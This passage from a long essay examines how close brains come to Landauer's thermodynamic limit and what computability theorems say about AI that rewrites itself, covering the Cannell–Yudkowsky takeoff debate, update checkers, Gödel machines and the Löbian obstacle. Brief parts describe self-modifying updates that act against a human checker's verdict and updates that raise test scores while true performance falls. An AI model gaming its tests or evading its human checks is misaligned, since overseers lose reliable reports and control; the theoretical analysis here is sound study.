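The size of the gap also depends on which of a neuron's activities count as computing. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, consider a typical neuron that rests at −66 millivolts and fires when its inputs have raised it to −50. Treating the cell membrane as a capacitor, they find that resetting the voltage after each spike takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. They assume that the timing of a spike carries 6 bits, so each bit takes 4.5 × 10^-14 joules, roughly 15 million times the limit. Including leaks and inhibitory inputs, which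 this calculation ignores, would make the energy per bit about 100 times higher.

They then calculate that if 5,000 inputs together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, each contributes about 3.2 microvolts on average. Random thermal fluctuations in the same membrane are about 3.8 microvolts. So by the time an average input reaches the place where the spike begins, it is about as small as a detectable signal can be.

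Levy and his co-authors therefore propose a narrower definition of computation, under which the neuron computes only when it adds up the sodium channels that its inputs have activated at that place. Everything that brings the signals there counts as communication. They hypothesize that just before a spike, the last few inputs supply barely enough energy to move the last electrical charge needed to open a channel, so this step could work close to kT ln 2 per bit. The new definition does not lower the neuron's total energy use, and by their own accounting, communication then makes up 99.998% of it.

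Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, apply a broader definition to the whole human cortex. A preprint of the study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio of communication to computation at just over 20. These numbers depend on how the researchers divide the energy budget, but every version finds that a neuron's computation takes about 10^8 times the ideal energy per bit.

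Levy and Calvert also asked how many inputs a neuron should need before it fires if evolution had made it as efficient as possible. Their theory predicts about 2,000, and their data suggest about 2,500. If this is right, cortical neurons are close to as efficient as they can be, given the energy that communication requires. They can still use a hundred million times the thermodynamic minimum because the theory assumes living cells and their wiring, while Landauer's limit does not.

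Computer chips also use much of their energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

### How one estimate reaches 79%

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, reach a completely different conclusion. They calculate that the brain's information processing would need at least 2.37 watts under Landauer's limit. They estimate that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, which makes it 79% efficient.

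Ma and Guo base their calculation on a model they call the neural sphere, a group of simulated neurons arranged on the surface of a sphere with their connections inside. When they start the neurons firing, the activity usually settles into a long repeating pattern. In one sphere of ten neurons, the pattern repeats every 288 milliseconds. Different starting conditions can lead to different patterns, and Ma and Guo treat each pattern as a piece of stored information. Scaling the model up to 86 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, they estimate that the brain can do at most 6.24 × 10^18 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with decimal places) per second. That would match about 78,000 of the latest graphics processors.

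At body temperature, 2.37 watts corresponds to erasing about 8 × 10^20 bits per second, or 128 bits for each of the 6.24 × 10^18 operations. Ma and Guo use 64-bit numbers, so they appear to assume that the brain erases two numbers in every operation. But they acknowledge that their neural sphere is not well suited to floating-point arithmetic. Converting the brain's activity into computer operations may help to compare it with a processor, but it doesn't measure how many bits the brain erases.

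The assumed rate is more than nine billion bits per second for each neuron. If a neuron fires eight times a second, as Levy, Berger and Fleidervish assume, each spike would have to account for over a billion bits, compared with their figure of six bits.

A group of spike trains never carries more information than the sum of what each train carries alone, so Ma and Guo could not close the gap by arguing that the information is in the pattern formed by the whole group. Precise timing would not close it either. Ma and Guo use the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, as the physical limit in one of their comparisons. If a neuron could control the moment of each spike that precisely, each spike would carry about 140 bits, and the whole brain about 10^14 bits per second. That is still eight million times less than 8 × 10^20, and real neurons are far less precise.

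In their 2020 version, Levy and Calvert derive a rate of just over 7 bits per second per neuron, or roughly 1.3 × 10^11 bits per second for the cortex's approximately 19 billion neurons. Ma and Guo's rate is about six billion times higher. The power figures differ by a factor of 30 at most, and using the same one for both would widen the gap between the two efficiency estimates. The disagreement therefore comes almost entirely from the number of bits.

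| Estimate | What counts as information | Energy used, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Karbowski, synapse | Bits crossing one synapse | About 140,000 |
| Laughlin and colleagues, blowfly eye | Bits about the light in one cell's signal | More than 10 million |
| Levy and colleagues, simple neuron | 6 bits per spike | About 15 million, or over a billion with leaks and inhibition |
| Levy and Calvert, human cortex | Bits computed by each neuron | About 100 million |
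| Ma and Guo, whole brain | Apparently 128 bits per floating-point operation | 1.26 |

The calculation also has smaller problems. Ma and Guo take the 3 watts from a 2003 paper about the cortex, but their limit covers all 86 billion of the brain's neurons, most of which are outside the cortex. If they had used the brain's full 20 watts, the efficiency would have been 12%. Their second method of estimating the brain's computing power gives 1.72 × 10^18 operations per second. With that figure and the original 3 watts, the efficiency would be about 22%.

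Ma and Guo call their limit "merely a rough reference", but they also treat the high efficiency as evidence that their estimates of the brain's capacity are reasonable. This is circular, because the high efficiency follows from those estimates.

Kaplan had anticipated this kind of claim in his 2020 interview. He thought that most of the brain's computation is probably visible as information passing between synapses, and that anyone who places the brain near the Landauer limit has to assume something very different. Each neuron could in theory do a great deal of hidden computation. But neurons are fairly similar across species, and Kaplan found it implausible that animals with only a few neurons do so much computation inside each one.

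### Cannell's argument about AI takeoff

The same question has come up in a dispute about how suddenly AI might surpass people. The dispute took place mainly on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than the thermodynamic limits allow. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that it is within about one order of magnitude of those limits.

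Cannell argues that if brains are a million times less efficient than hardware could be, engineers could still improve computers a millionfold after AI had caught up with people. This might take two decades at the usual pace, but an intelligence explosion could make it much faster. If brains are already near the practical limits, engineers will have made most of the possible improvements by the time AI matches people, so a sudden takeoff is less likely.

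He reached his estimate by adding three costs to Landauer's minimum:

- **Reliability.** A bit stored with an energy of 0.02 electronvolts, close to the limit, ends up wrong about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is about 1%, and a really reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the limit.
- **Analogue arithmetic.** A synapse does something like multiplying an incoming signal by a stored weight. To do this by adding up noisy electrical charges, with the precision of an 8-bit number, takes about 100,000 charges. For all the brain's synapses together, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
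- **Wiring.** Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to use at least the minimum energy to pass on a bit. The brain's wiring would then need roughly another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell takes the brain's power to be about 10 watts, so on these figures the brain would be within roughly a factor of ten of the minimum.

### The objections

In 2023 Cannell used this analysis to criticize Yudkowsky's views on AI. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) replied to each of Cannell's three energy requirements.

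The reply on reliability is that when a machine erases a bit, it can in principle recover most of the energy that held the bit in place, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. The 2014 experiment with a trapped particle supports this, because slow erasure took far less energy than the height of the barrier protecting the bit.

According to the reply, nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analogue. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so multiplying them and then discarding them needs to dissipate no more than about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that Cannell's method requires. But this figure assumes that the multiplier erases nothing along the way. An ordinary digital multiplier has many gates that each lose information, so its minimum would be higher.

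Moving a bit along a wire does not erase it. The reply gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. On Earth, light and superconductors can carry signals with very little loss. Cannell had considered both but thought them impractical for the short connections inside a chip.

These objections largely explain why one person put the brain six orders of magnitude from the limit and another put it only one away. Cannell's figures imply that the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second. At 0.32 electronvolts each, these would need at most 5 × 10^-5 watts, so a 10-watt brain uses 200,000 to two million times the minimum. The higher figure is close to Yudkowsky's, though it uses Cannell's own estimate of what the brain does.

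In the comments below the reply, Cannell said he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which people know how to build and which he thinks include the brain. He agreed that reversible computers could eventually be more efficient. He also accepted another commenter's criticism that he often didn't specify conventional computers, and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". He didn't think this weakened his case against Yudkowsky, which concerned an AI improving itself in the near future on ordinary graphics processors.

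Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to the idea that the brain is near any such limit. To pass on one spike, a synapse releases thousands of transmitter molecules, which the cells must later reabsorb. Thousands of ions flow into the receiving cell, which must pump them back out. Each step wastes energy, and Yudkowsky could not see how the process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit.

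Cannell answered that besides passing on one bit, a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it, amplifies the result and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. He agreed that a synapse would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude if it did only the work of a single AND gate. Yudkowsky replied that none of these tasks explains why the cell needs so many molecules.

Cannell's answer explains why a synapse should use more energy than one bit requires, but not why it should use as much as it does. An engineer might need 8-bit multiplication to simulate a synapse accurately, but the brain may not need that precision for what the synapse contributes to thinking. As with Ma and Guo's estimate, the efficiency depends on how much computation is attributed to the synapse.

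### The prize contest

A LessWrong member sympathetic to Cannell's view offered prizes for technical arguments about it, and the contest drew more than a hundred comments. Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and spxtr won $150 each, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Cannell helped pay for the prizes. The organiser, who described himself as a layman, judged whether the entries were novel and substantive, and did not consider general arguments about takeoff.

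The winning entries did most to undermine the wiring estimate. At Erdil's suggestion, spxtr worked out an example using a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. The cable loses about nine tenths of the signal's power as heat, but it could in theory carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss per bit is only about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Cannell had given about 10 femtojoules as the minimum for an electronic wire. This counterexample uses ordinary metal at an ordinary temperature.

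When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, it rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously. Byrnes explained that this makes it wrong to picture the wire as a row of tiles. Its parts never hold separate bits, so they don't have to copy a bit from one to the next and erase the old value each time.

The organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's ideas, but by the end he was "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. This was one person's verdict on a forum debate, and he recommended peer review. But anyone can check the cable calculation, and it refutes the claim that every metal wire must lose as much energy as Cannell's model predicts.

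### Physics and engineering

The laws of physics limit a 20-watt system at body temperature to about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second and set a minimum energy for each unavoidable erasure. The other energy losses Cannell describes come from the way people build chips and the way brains grow. A thick coaxial cable would be useless inside a skull or a processor, and designers of small, fast devices may have to accept losses that the laws of thermodynamics do not require.

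Such engineering limits can still be very important. The 2023 reply grants that the brain might be the most efficient computer anyone can build, in which case the practical limits would be much tighter than the thermodynamic ones. But a claim about practical limits needs evidence about materials and manufacturing, and a new invention can overturn it. Wolpert told Carlsmith that silicon computers were seven or eight orders of magnitude less efficient than the Landauer limit, so both brains and computers seem to be very far from it.

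Some of the brain's constraints also do not apply to machines. A brain has to grow from living cells, run on food and stay cool enough to survive. Cannell calculates that a brain running at a million times its normal speed would need about 10 megawatts and would be hotter than the surface of the sun. No head could withstand that heat, but a machine can spread the same work over a large building with its own cooling. Energy per operation may not be the main expense. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would need 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

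### What the operations are for

Energy per bit also doesn't measure how useful the bits are. A neuron uses the same energy for a spike whether the person is finding a proof or making a mistake in one, and a great mathematician's brain uses about as much power as anyone else's.

A better method can save as much energy as an enormous improvement in hardware. To find the shortest route through 20 cities, checking every tour takes at least 60 million times as many steps as Bellman's method. A computer already at the Landauer limit could therefore cut its energy use by a similar factor by changing only its program.

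Cannell left software out of his 2022 analysis. He later said he believes the brain's algorithms are efficient too, because his theory of how brains learn had correctly predicted that AI would improve with larger networks and more data. He acknowledged that this argument was "softer and less quantitative". Success with larger networks is some evidence that brains and AI systems learn in similar ways, but it doesn't rule out a much better way of learning. Even if Cannell were right about the brain's energy efficiency, an AI could still surpass people by making better use of each operation.

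## What theorems say about a machine that rewrites itself

An AI that found a better way of learning might rewrite its own code to use it, and the improved version might then find a better way still. Even after a million such improvements, the program could not solve the halting problem, because the halting theorem applies to every program, including those that rewrite themselves.

### A program and its rewrites

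Suppose a program, the seed, is asked whether some other program will ever halt, and it rewrites itself as many times as it needs to before printing an answer. Turing's universal machine can run the seed from a description on its tape. Whenever the seed changes one of its instructions, the universal machine changes the corresponding symbols on the tape. The machine's rules never change, just as a laptop's processor stays the same when its software updates itself. So one fixed program, made up of the universal machine and the original seed, produces every answer that any later version gives. If those answers were always right, this program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

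This holds even if the seed rewrites the part of itself that does the rewriting, or if the number of rewrites varies from one question to the next.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a more general version that allows for outside help. Let A be any source of answers that an AI can consult, such as a database or an oracle for an undecidable problem. The AI may change its problem-solver, its stored data, its training method, its tests and its way of improving itself, as long as a program with access to A could carry out each change. Anything the self-modifying AI can decide, a fixed program with access to A could decide too, so the AI cannot decide which programs with access to A halt. For example, an AI that started with a perfect oracle for the ordinary halting problem could not solve the harder halting problem for programs that use that oracle,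 even by rewriting itself.

To get past a limit of this kind, an AI needs a better source of answers, not better code. An agent that forwards each question to an oracle can answer everything the oracle can, however simple its code. Ordinary training data is not enough, because any fixed body of data is finite and a programmer could have written it into the seed. The AI would need something like the physical constant that Deutsch considered, which has endless digits that no program can compute.

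An endless series of ever-better halting checkers is easy to describe. The first stores the right answer for one program in a table, the second stores the right answers for two, and so on. Each checker is an ordinary program, but no program can produce the whole series, because it could then determine whether any program number *n* halts by producing the *n*th checker and looking up the answer.

None of this limits how fast an AI can improve in practice, as Lu repeatedly stresses. His example is an AI that stores the answers to more and more solved cases, so it can quickly answer a growing range of questions. The theorem also allows an AI to improve by replacing a search through every tour of 20 cities with Bellman's method.

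*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) tentatively offers a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, then the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could already solve it. The argument uses "can solve" in two senses. A student who cannot solve an equation on Monday may learn how to by Friday. She has improved, even if we say she could solve it all along because she was able to learn how.

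### Guesses that end up right

The proof covers only programs that commit to an answer, so it does not apply to the guessing program from the discussion of Lucas, which first answers "runs forever" and changes its answer if the program stops, and so always ends up right.

Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam studied such procedures in 1965. They allowed a program to change its answer any finite number of times and counted only the last one. Lu restates a classic theorem that such a program can settle exactly the same questions as a program that has a halting oracle but cannot revise its answers. So, in a sense, an AI that may always revise its answers can do more than any program that has to stop and decide without an oracle.

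No program can calculate, for every question, a time by which the guess is sure to be right, even though the guess changes at most once. With such a program, we could run the guessing program until that time and read off the answer, which would solve the halting problem.

In practice, people often stop when the answers stop changing. Lu tested this approach on simulated learners that had to work out a yes-or-no rule by questioning a teacher, with a permitted error rate of 2%. In one set of 600 trials, the learners that stopped once their predictions looked stable still exceeded the permitted rate in 193 trials.

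A learner can sometimes know that it has finished, if it knows enough about the problem beforehand. In one of Lu's examples, the learner knows that the rule uses some of a number's last three binary digits, and that the answer is "yes" if an odd number of those digits are 1s. It asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and gets "no", "yes" and "yes". Two rules fit these answers. One uses the last two digits, and the other uses only the third digit from the end. They give different answers for 1, so if the learner had asked about 1 instead of 6, it would have known the answer for every number. But Lu proves that no program can work out from arbitrary code which questions would be enough.

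A person can use the guessing method too. If she lived forever, her last answer about every program would be right, but she would have no general way of knowing which answers were final. The method fails for some questions, such as whether a program halts on every possible input. Any program that revises its guesses about this will, in some cases, settle on the wrong answer or never settle at all.

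### Adopting new axioms

An AI that cannot prove something from its axioms could add a new one, as mathematicians sometimes do. For example, Gödel's second theorem shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so we can add "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an axiom. The new system can prove that a program searching Peano arithmetic for a contradiction will run forever, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. But the new system cannot prove its own consistency either, so we add that as another axiom, and so on. After infinitely many additions, we can combine all the axioms into one system and add the statement that this combined system is consistent.

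Turing studied such sequences in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, and Feferman took them further in 1962. Each step lets the system prove more. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that adding any axiom that Peano arithmetic cannot prove also makes the shortest proofs of some old theorems enormously shorter.

A program that adds axioms by a fixed rule is still one program, and the statements it eventually proves are the theorems of one formal system. If that system is consistent, it has its own Gödel sentence.

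Turing nevertheless found a surprising result. If a program runs forever, a suitable sequence of this kind will prove that it does, and the proof needs only one axiom after the first infinite series of additions. This seems to overcome Gödel's theorem, but the method hides the difficulty in the description of the sequence. Take the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture:

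1. Describe a sequence that adds the usual consistency axioms one at a time, but checks another even number before each addition.
2. If it ever finds a counterexample, it adds a different axiom, which states that the whole combined system is consistent.
3. In that case the combined system would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.
4. Now adopt the axiom that the combined system is consistent. It follows that the sequence never finds a counterexample, so Goldbach's conjecture is true.

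The reasoning is valid, but the axiom in step 4 is true only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so anyone who wants to be sure of the axiom has to settle the conjecture first. Feferman used stronger axioms, which state that if a system proves a statement for each individual number, then the statement holds for all numbers. He showed that sequences of these axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic. Again, no program can pick out the right descriptions of the sequences, and nobody has shown that people can.

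Adding axioms can also make a system inconsistent, as in Feferman's example of a consistent system that becomes inconsistent when it gains an axiom stating its own consistency. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an open-ended AI should keep moving to new frameworks that settle questions the old ones could not. The paper accepts that several new frameworks may meet this requirement, that nothing in the old framework proves which is right, and that the chosen one may contain new contradictions.

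### Telling improvements from mistakes

Raye argued against self-improvement on the grounds that a system that revises itself cannot fully verify its successor. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) make this kind of claim exact. They consider a checker, a program that approves or rejects each proposed update and always reaches a decision, such as a set of tests or another AI. Ideally, it would approve every real improvement and nothing else.

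No checker can correctly decide whether every proposed update is an improvement, even for a very simple idea of improvement. Suppose a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. Someone then proposes an update that runs the checker on this very proposal, outputs 0 if the checker approves it, and outputs 1 if the checker rejects it. The update is therefore an improvement only if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way.

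The update has to contain its own text. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can obtain their own text without an endless series of copies inside copies. Yampolskiy nevertheless counts a regress of this sort among the obstacles to self-improvement, because a system would need all its memory just to model itself. An English instruction can also reproduce itself: *Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code inside itself and can then modify it. They find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to their own workings.

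Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first result is close to Rice's theorem. They then consider an easier task, in which a program, the searcher, only has to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any. The searcher may even read the code that generates the proposals. This task is also impossible. Suppose the first proposal is a program that outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 otherwise, and all the other proposals are copies of the current program. If the searcher chooses the first proposal, its choice is not an improvement. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

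Letting the checker make random choices does not help, just as giving a machine a fair coin does not let it decide any problem it could not decide without one. Keeping the checker's code secret makes the fatal update harder to construct, but the update still exists.

The theorems do not apply to a checker that consults a person, which is why Moser and colleagues recommend occasional human judgement. But if an update could obtain the person's verdict and act against it, that person would be in the same position as Alice.

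All of these constructions need updates that can run for an unlimited time. If the score instead counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and the number of proposals is finite, a checker can run each proposal up to the limit and compare the scores without error. The contrary update then fails, because it would have to run the whole checker inside itself. The checker takes longer than the time limit, so the update would run out of time and score 0.

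This guarantee concerns the test score, which may not be what people care about. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of updates in which the test score rises every time while true performance falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the test counts only answers that arrive within a time limit. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly to score. Each update makes one task fast and gives up on another:

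| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1st update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2nd update | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3rd update | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4th update | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5th update | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The checker correctly approves every update, and nobody is trying to deceive it. The last version is worse only if slow answers count as fully correct, and someone who needs quick answers might prefer it. But the same kind of decline could happen in anything else that a test leaves out. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal this decline. Nobody yet knows how bad the problem can get if the AI adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

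*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to general intelligence, defined as good performance on a stated range of tasks with limited resources. Majumdar argues that no program, including the AI itself, can correctly certify which AIs are generally intelligent, and concludes that self-improvement schemes that rely on such certificates are ill-posed. This rules out a certifier that works for every possible AI, but an engineer could still prove something about a particular design, and an AI could improve without a certificate.

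### Gödel machines

A checker can avoid approving bad updates if it is allowed to reject some good ones. In the extreme case, it rejects everything. A more useful design is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) presents it as a rigorous blueprint for an agent that makes the best possible use of limited hardware.

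One part of the machine works on its tasks while another searches for proofs. Schmidhuber gives the proof searcher axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial code and what counts as success. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after it has found a proof that making the change now will lead to more success, on average, than keeping the present code and continuing to search. A change that brings a small gain now but prevents a larger one later therefore does not qualify.

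If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change it should have expected to be harmful. But Moser and colleagues show that every checker of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. With their simple score, proving that an update is better can require proving that the current program runs forever, and no sound system can prove this for every program that does.

The Gödel machine also cannot strengthen its axioms in the way Turing and Feferman studied. Hegelich and colleagues point out that it may replace its axioms only with statements that follow from the original ones. A machine that starts with Peano arithmetic could therefore never add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, however useful that axiom might be. It is also difficult in practice to prove that a change will be useful in the real world, which is why existing self-improving systems rely on tests.

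### Trusting an equally strong successor

A Gödel machine could approve a faster sorting routine by proving that it gives the same results as the old one. Approving a successor that will make its own decisions is harder. Suppose the successor uses the same axioms as the present machine and will take any action it can prove to be good. The present machine cannot predict which proofs the successor will find, so it needs the general principle that if these axioms prove an action is good, then it is good.

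Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. Let T be a system that contains enough arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. So if T accepted this principle for every P, it would prove every statement, including false ones. The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the axiom "P is false" to T. The enlarged system can conclude that T does not prove P.
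3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
4. Only an inconsistent system can do that. So "P is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequences for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called the problem the Löbian obstacle. A machine can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable. But then each generation has weaker axioms than the one before, and after enough generations the axioms can't be weakened any further. This may matter less in practice, since the builders could start with a system strong enough to allow a billion generations, and few tasks would reveal the difference between one generation and the next.

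Researchers have suggested several ways of doing better. One is to accept a weaker guarantee. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a system in which all generations use the same axioms, but each can show only that its successors will be safe for some unspecified number of steps, rather than forever. Another is to trust only proofs whose formulas stay within a fixed level of complexity. Peano arithmetic can prove that its own proofs of this kind are reliable, using the same limited definition of truth that Artemov uses, so a machine could approve a successor that keeps within such a limit.

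A machine that trusts its successors too much has a different problem. Suppose it has to make some change eventually but loses nothing by waiting. If it can prove that its successor will make the change, it can leave the job to the successor. The successor can reason the same way, and if every later generation does too, the change never happens. Yampolskiy lists this "procrastination paradox" as another obstacle to self-improvement.

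A second approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a reasoner can consistently have almost exact knowledge of its own degrees of belief. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but not that it is exactly 0.7. This small uncertainty is enough to avoid the contradictions. They proved only that such a reasoner is possible in principle and did not provide a program for one. Benja Fallenstein found that such a reasoner can still procrastinate forever.

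In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues described a program called a logical inductor. It sets prices for mathematical statements, as a betting market would, and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, it comes to assign a high probability to the statement that its axioms will not produce a contradiction in proofs up to any length that a program can specify. It also learns to rely on its own future judgements. But these guarantees have the same weakness as guessing in the limit, because they put no bound on how long this takes. The program is also far too slow to use, and it only assigns probabilities to statements, without choosing actions.

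None of these approaches lets a machine prove that all its own reasoning is sound, but this is an obstacle only for a machine that demands such a proof before it acts. People teach students who may come to reason better than they do, without ever proving that the students' reasoning is sound. If Chalmers is right that a reasoner who is certain of its own consistency becomes inconsistent, teachers couldn't prove that their own reasoning is sound either.

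### Thirty bits in a billion generations

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney looked for a limit on how much a program can gain by rewriting itself without outside input. His measure was description length (also called Kolmogorov complexity), the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A short program can produce a million zeros, but a program that produces a given string of a million random digits almost certainly has to be about as long as the string itself.

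Suppose the first program outputs the second, the second outputs the third, and so on. A description of the *n*th program needs only the first program, the number *n*, and the instruction to keep running each output until program *n* appears. The first program and the instruction have a fixed length, so the description grows only by the bits needed to write down *n*, which is about log₂ *n*. After a billion generations, this is about 30 bits, enough to store a nine-digit number. Yampolskiy, who reports the proof, takes it to imply that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

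*A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes Mahoney as saying that self-improvement, in his sense, uses no information that was unavailable at the start. Mahoney therefore did not count machine learning, human education or biological evolution as self-improvement.

Some writers go further and wrongly claim that no machine can output a machine with a longer description than its own. Peter de Blanc's counterexample, given in McCabe (2008), *Is there a model for RSI?*, is a machine that copies itself and adds 1 to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and there are only finitely many descriptions up to any given length, so some descendants must have longer descriptions than the first machine. Mahoney's bound allows this kind of growth, but the later machines can do nothing that the first one couldn't.

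The example also shows why description length does not measure capability. It can increase while a machine's abilities stay the same. A machine can also become far more capable with almost no change in its description length. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and went on to beat the strongest existing chess program. Its final network contained millions of numbers, but anyone with the training program, the rules of chess and the starting point of its random-number generator could in principle reproduce them all. The final network therefore has a short description, hardly longer than the untrained network's.

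In a discussion of *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, one commenter describes the complexity argument that a machine gains nothing by building other machines, because it can build only those it could already simulate. The commenter replies that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation. In the 1940s, John von Neumann thought about machines that build other machines, and he too related complexity to abilities. Zhang and colleagues quote his definition of it as "the potentiality to do things". He thought that machines below a certain size could build only simpler ones, while those above it could build machines with greater potential than their own.

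Mahoney's bound limits what a closed system can find out about the world. An AI that receives no new data may discover any number of theorems, but it cannot learn the result of an experiment if its starting information doesn't determine that result. Connecting several closed AIs would not help. Hegelich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about groups of agents, since a fixed group with fixed rules is itself a closed program.

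### Training on one's own output

Language models learn from text, and they produce a growing share of the text available. Zenil (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* that a model that increasingly trains on its own output will get worse, for two reasons.

First, a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses rare things. If a word makes up one in a million of the words a model produces, a sample of 100,000 words will miss it about nine times out of ten. When that happens, a new model that copies the sample's frequencies will never use the word, and neither will its successors. Second, the model drifts, because every round of training introduces small random errors. Training on real data limits these errors, but without it they accumulate.

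The result depends on how much of the training signal comes from outside. Zenil proves the decline for models in which this share falls to zero. If the share stays above some fixed level, an ideal model with unlimited capacity approaches the true distribution. For example, if 10% of the data are real in every round, the original error shrinks by a tenth each time, and only about 0.5% of it is left after 50 rounds. The proof that rare things disappear also assumes that each generation learns from a sample of the same size, and a larger sample would lose fewer of them.

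Zenil adds that self-training can never increase a model's information about the world. That is correct, but information in this sense doesn't include the work needed to use it. The product of two large prime numbers contains all the information needed to identify them, yet finding them may take years. A model that trains on its own successful attempts at such problems could become much better at them without learning anything new about the world.

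Zenil applies the theorem to an intelligence explosion by arguing that an AI that improves itself more and more autonomously must eventually have almost no outside signal. This doesn't follow, because an AI can need less help from people and still get plenty of signal from elsewhere. Zenil's own definition of outside signal includes feedback from the environment, simulation results and any output confirmed by an independent verifier. An AI that runs its code to see whether it works, or submits its proofs to Lean, receives such a signal even if no person is involved.

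Zenil accepts that his theorems do not cover systems with a fixed external check, such as the rules of a game. But he argues that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended subjects, that a verifier trained on the model's own output would get worse along with the model, and that the model would learn to exploit a crude one. These problems are serious for tasks such as writing history or giving advice, where mistakes can go unnoticed for years. They are far smaller in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work.

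## How much room physics leaves for self-improvement, and what has been observed

In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compares the promise of superintelligence to that of a perpetual motion machine. He imagines a 1925 in which every major car maker is investing heavily to build the first car that needs no fuel. The second law of thermodynamics rules out such a car, and Lawrence suspects that a similar principle rules out what people now claim for superintelligence. He takes his inspiration from Maxwell's demon, because Landauer's limit connects the demon's decisions with heat. He admits that his mathematics is still a long way from establishing such a principle. In a footnote, he clarifies that he means a "superintelligence singularity", not superintelligence in general.

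The comparison with a perpetual motion machine does not work for self-improvement in general. Such a machine would have to run without fuel, or turn the heat of its surroundings into work with nowhere colder to send the waste. A self-improving AI does neither, because it takes in electricity and gives off heat like any other computer. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system does not fall, but a data centre is not a closed system. The law sets a minimum amount of heat for each erased bit but does not limit how useful each erasure can be.

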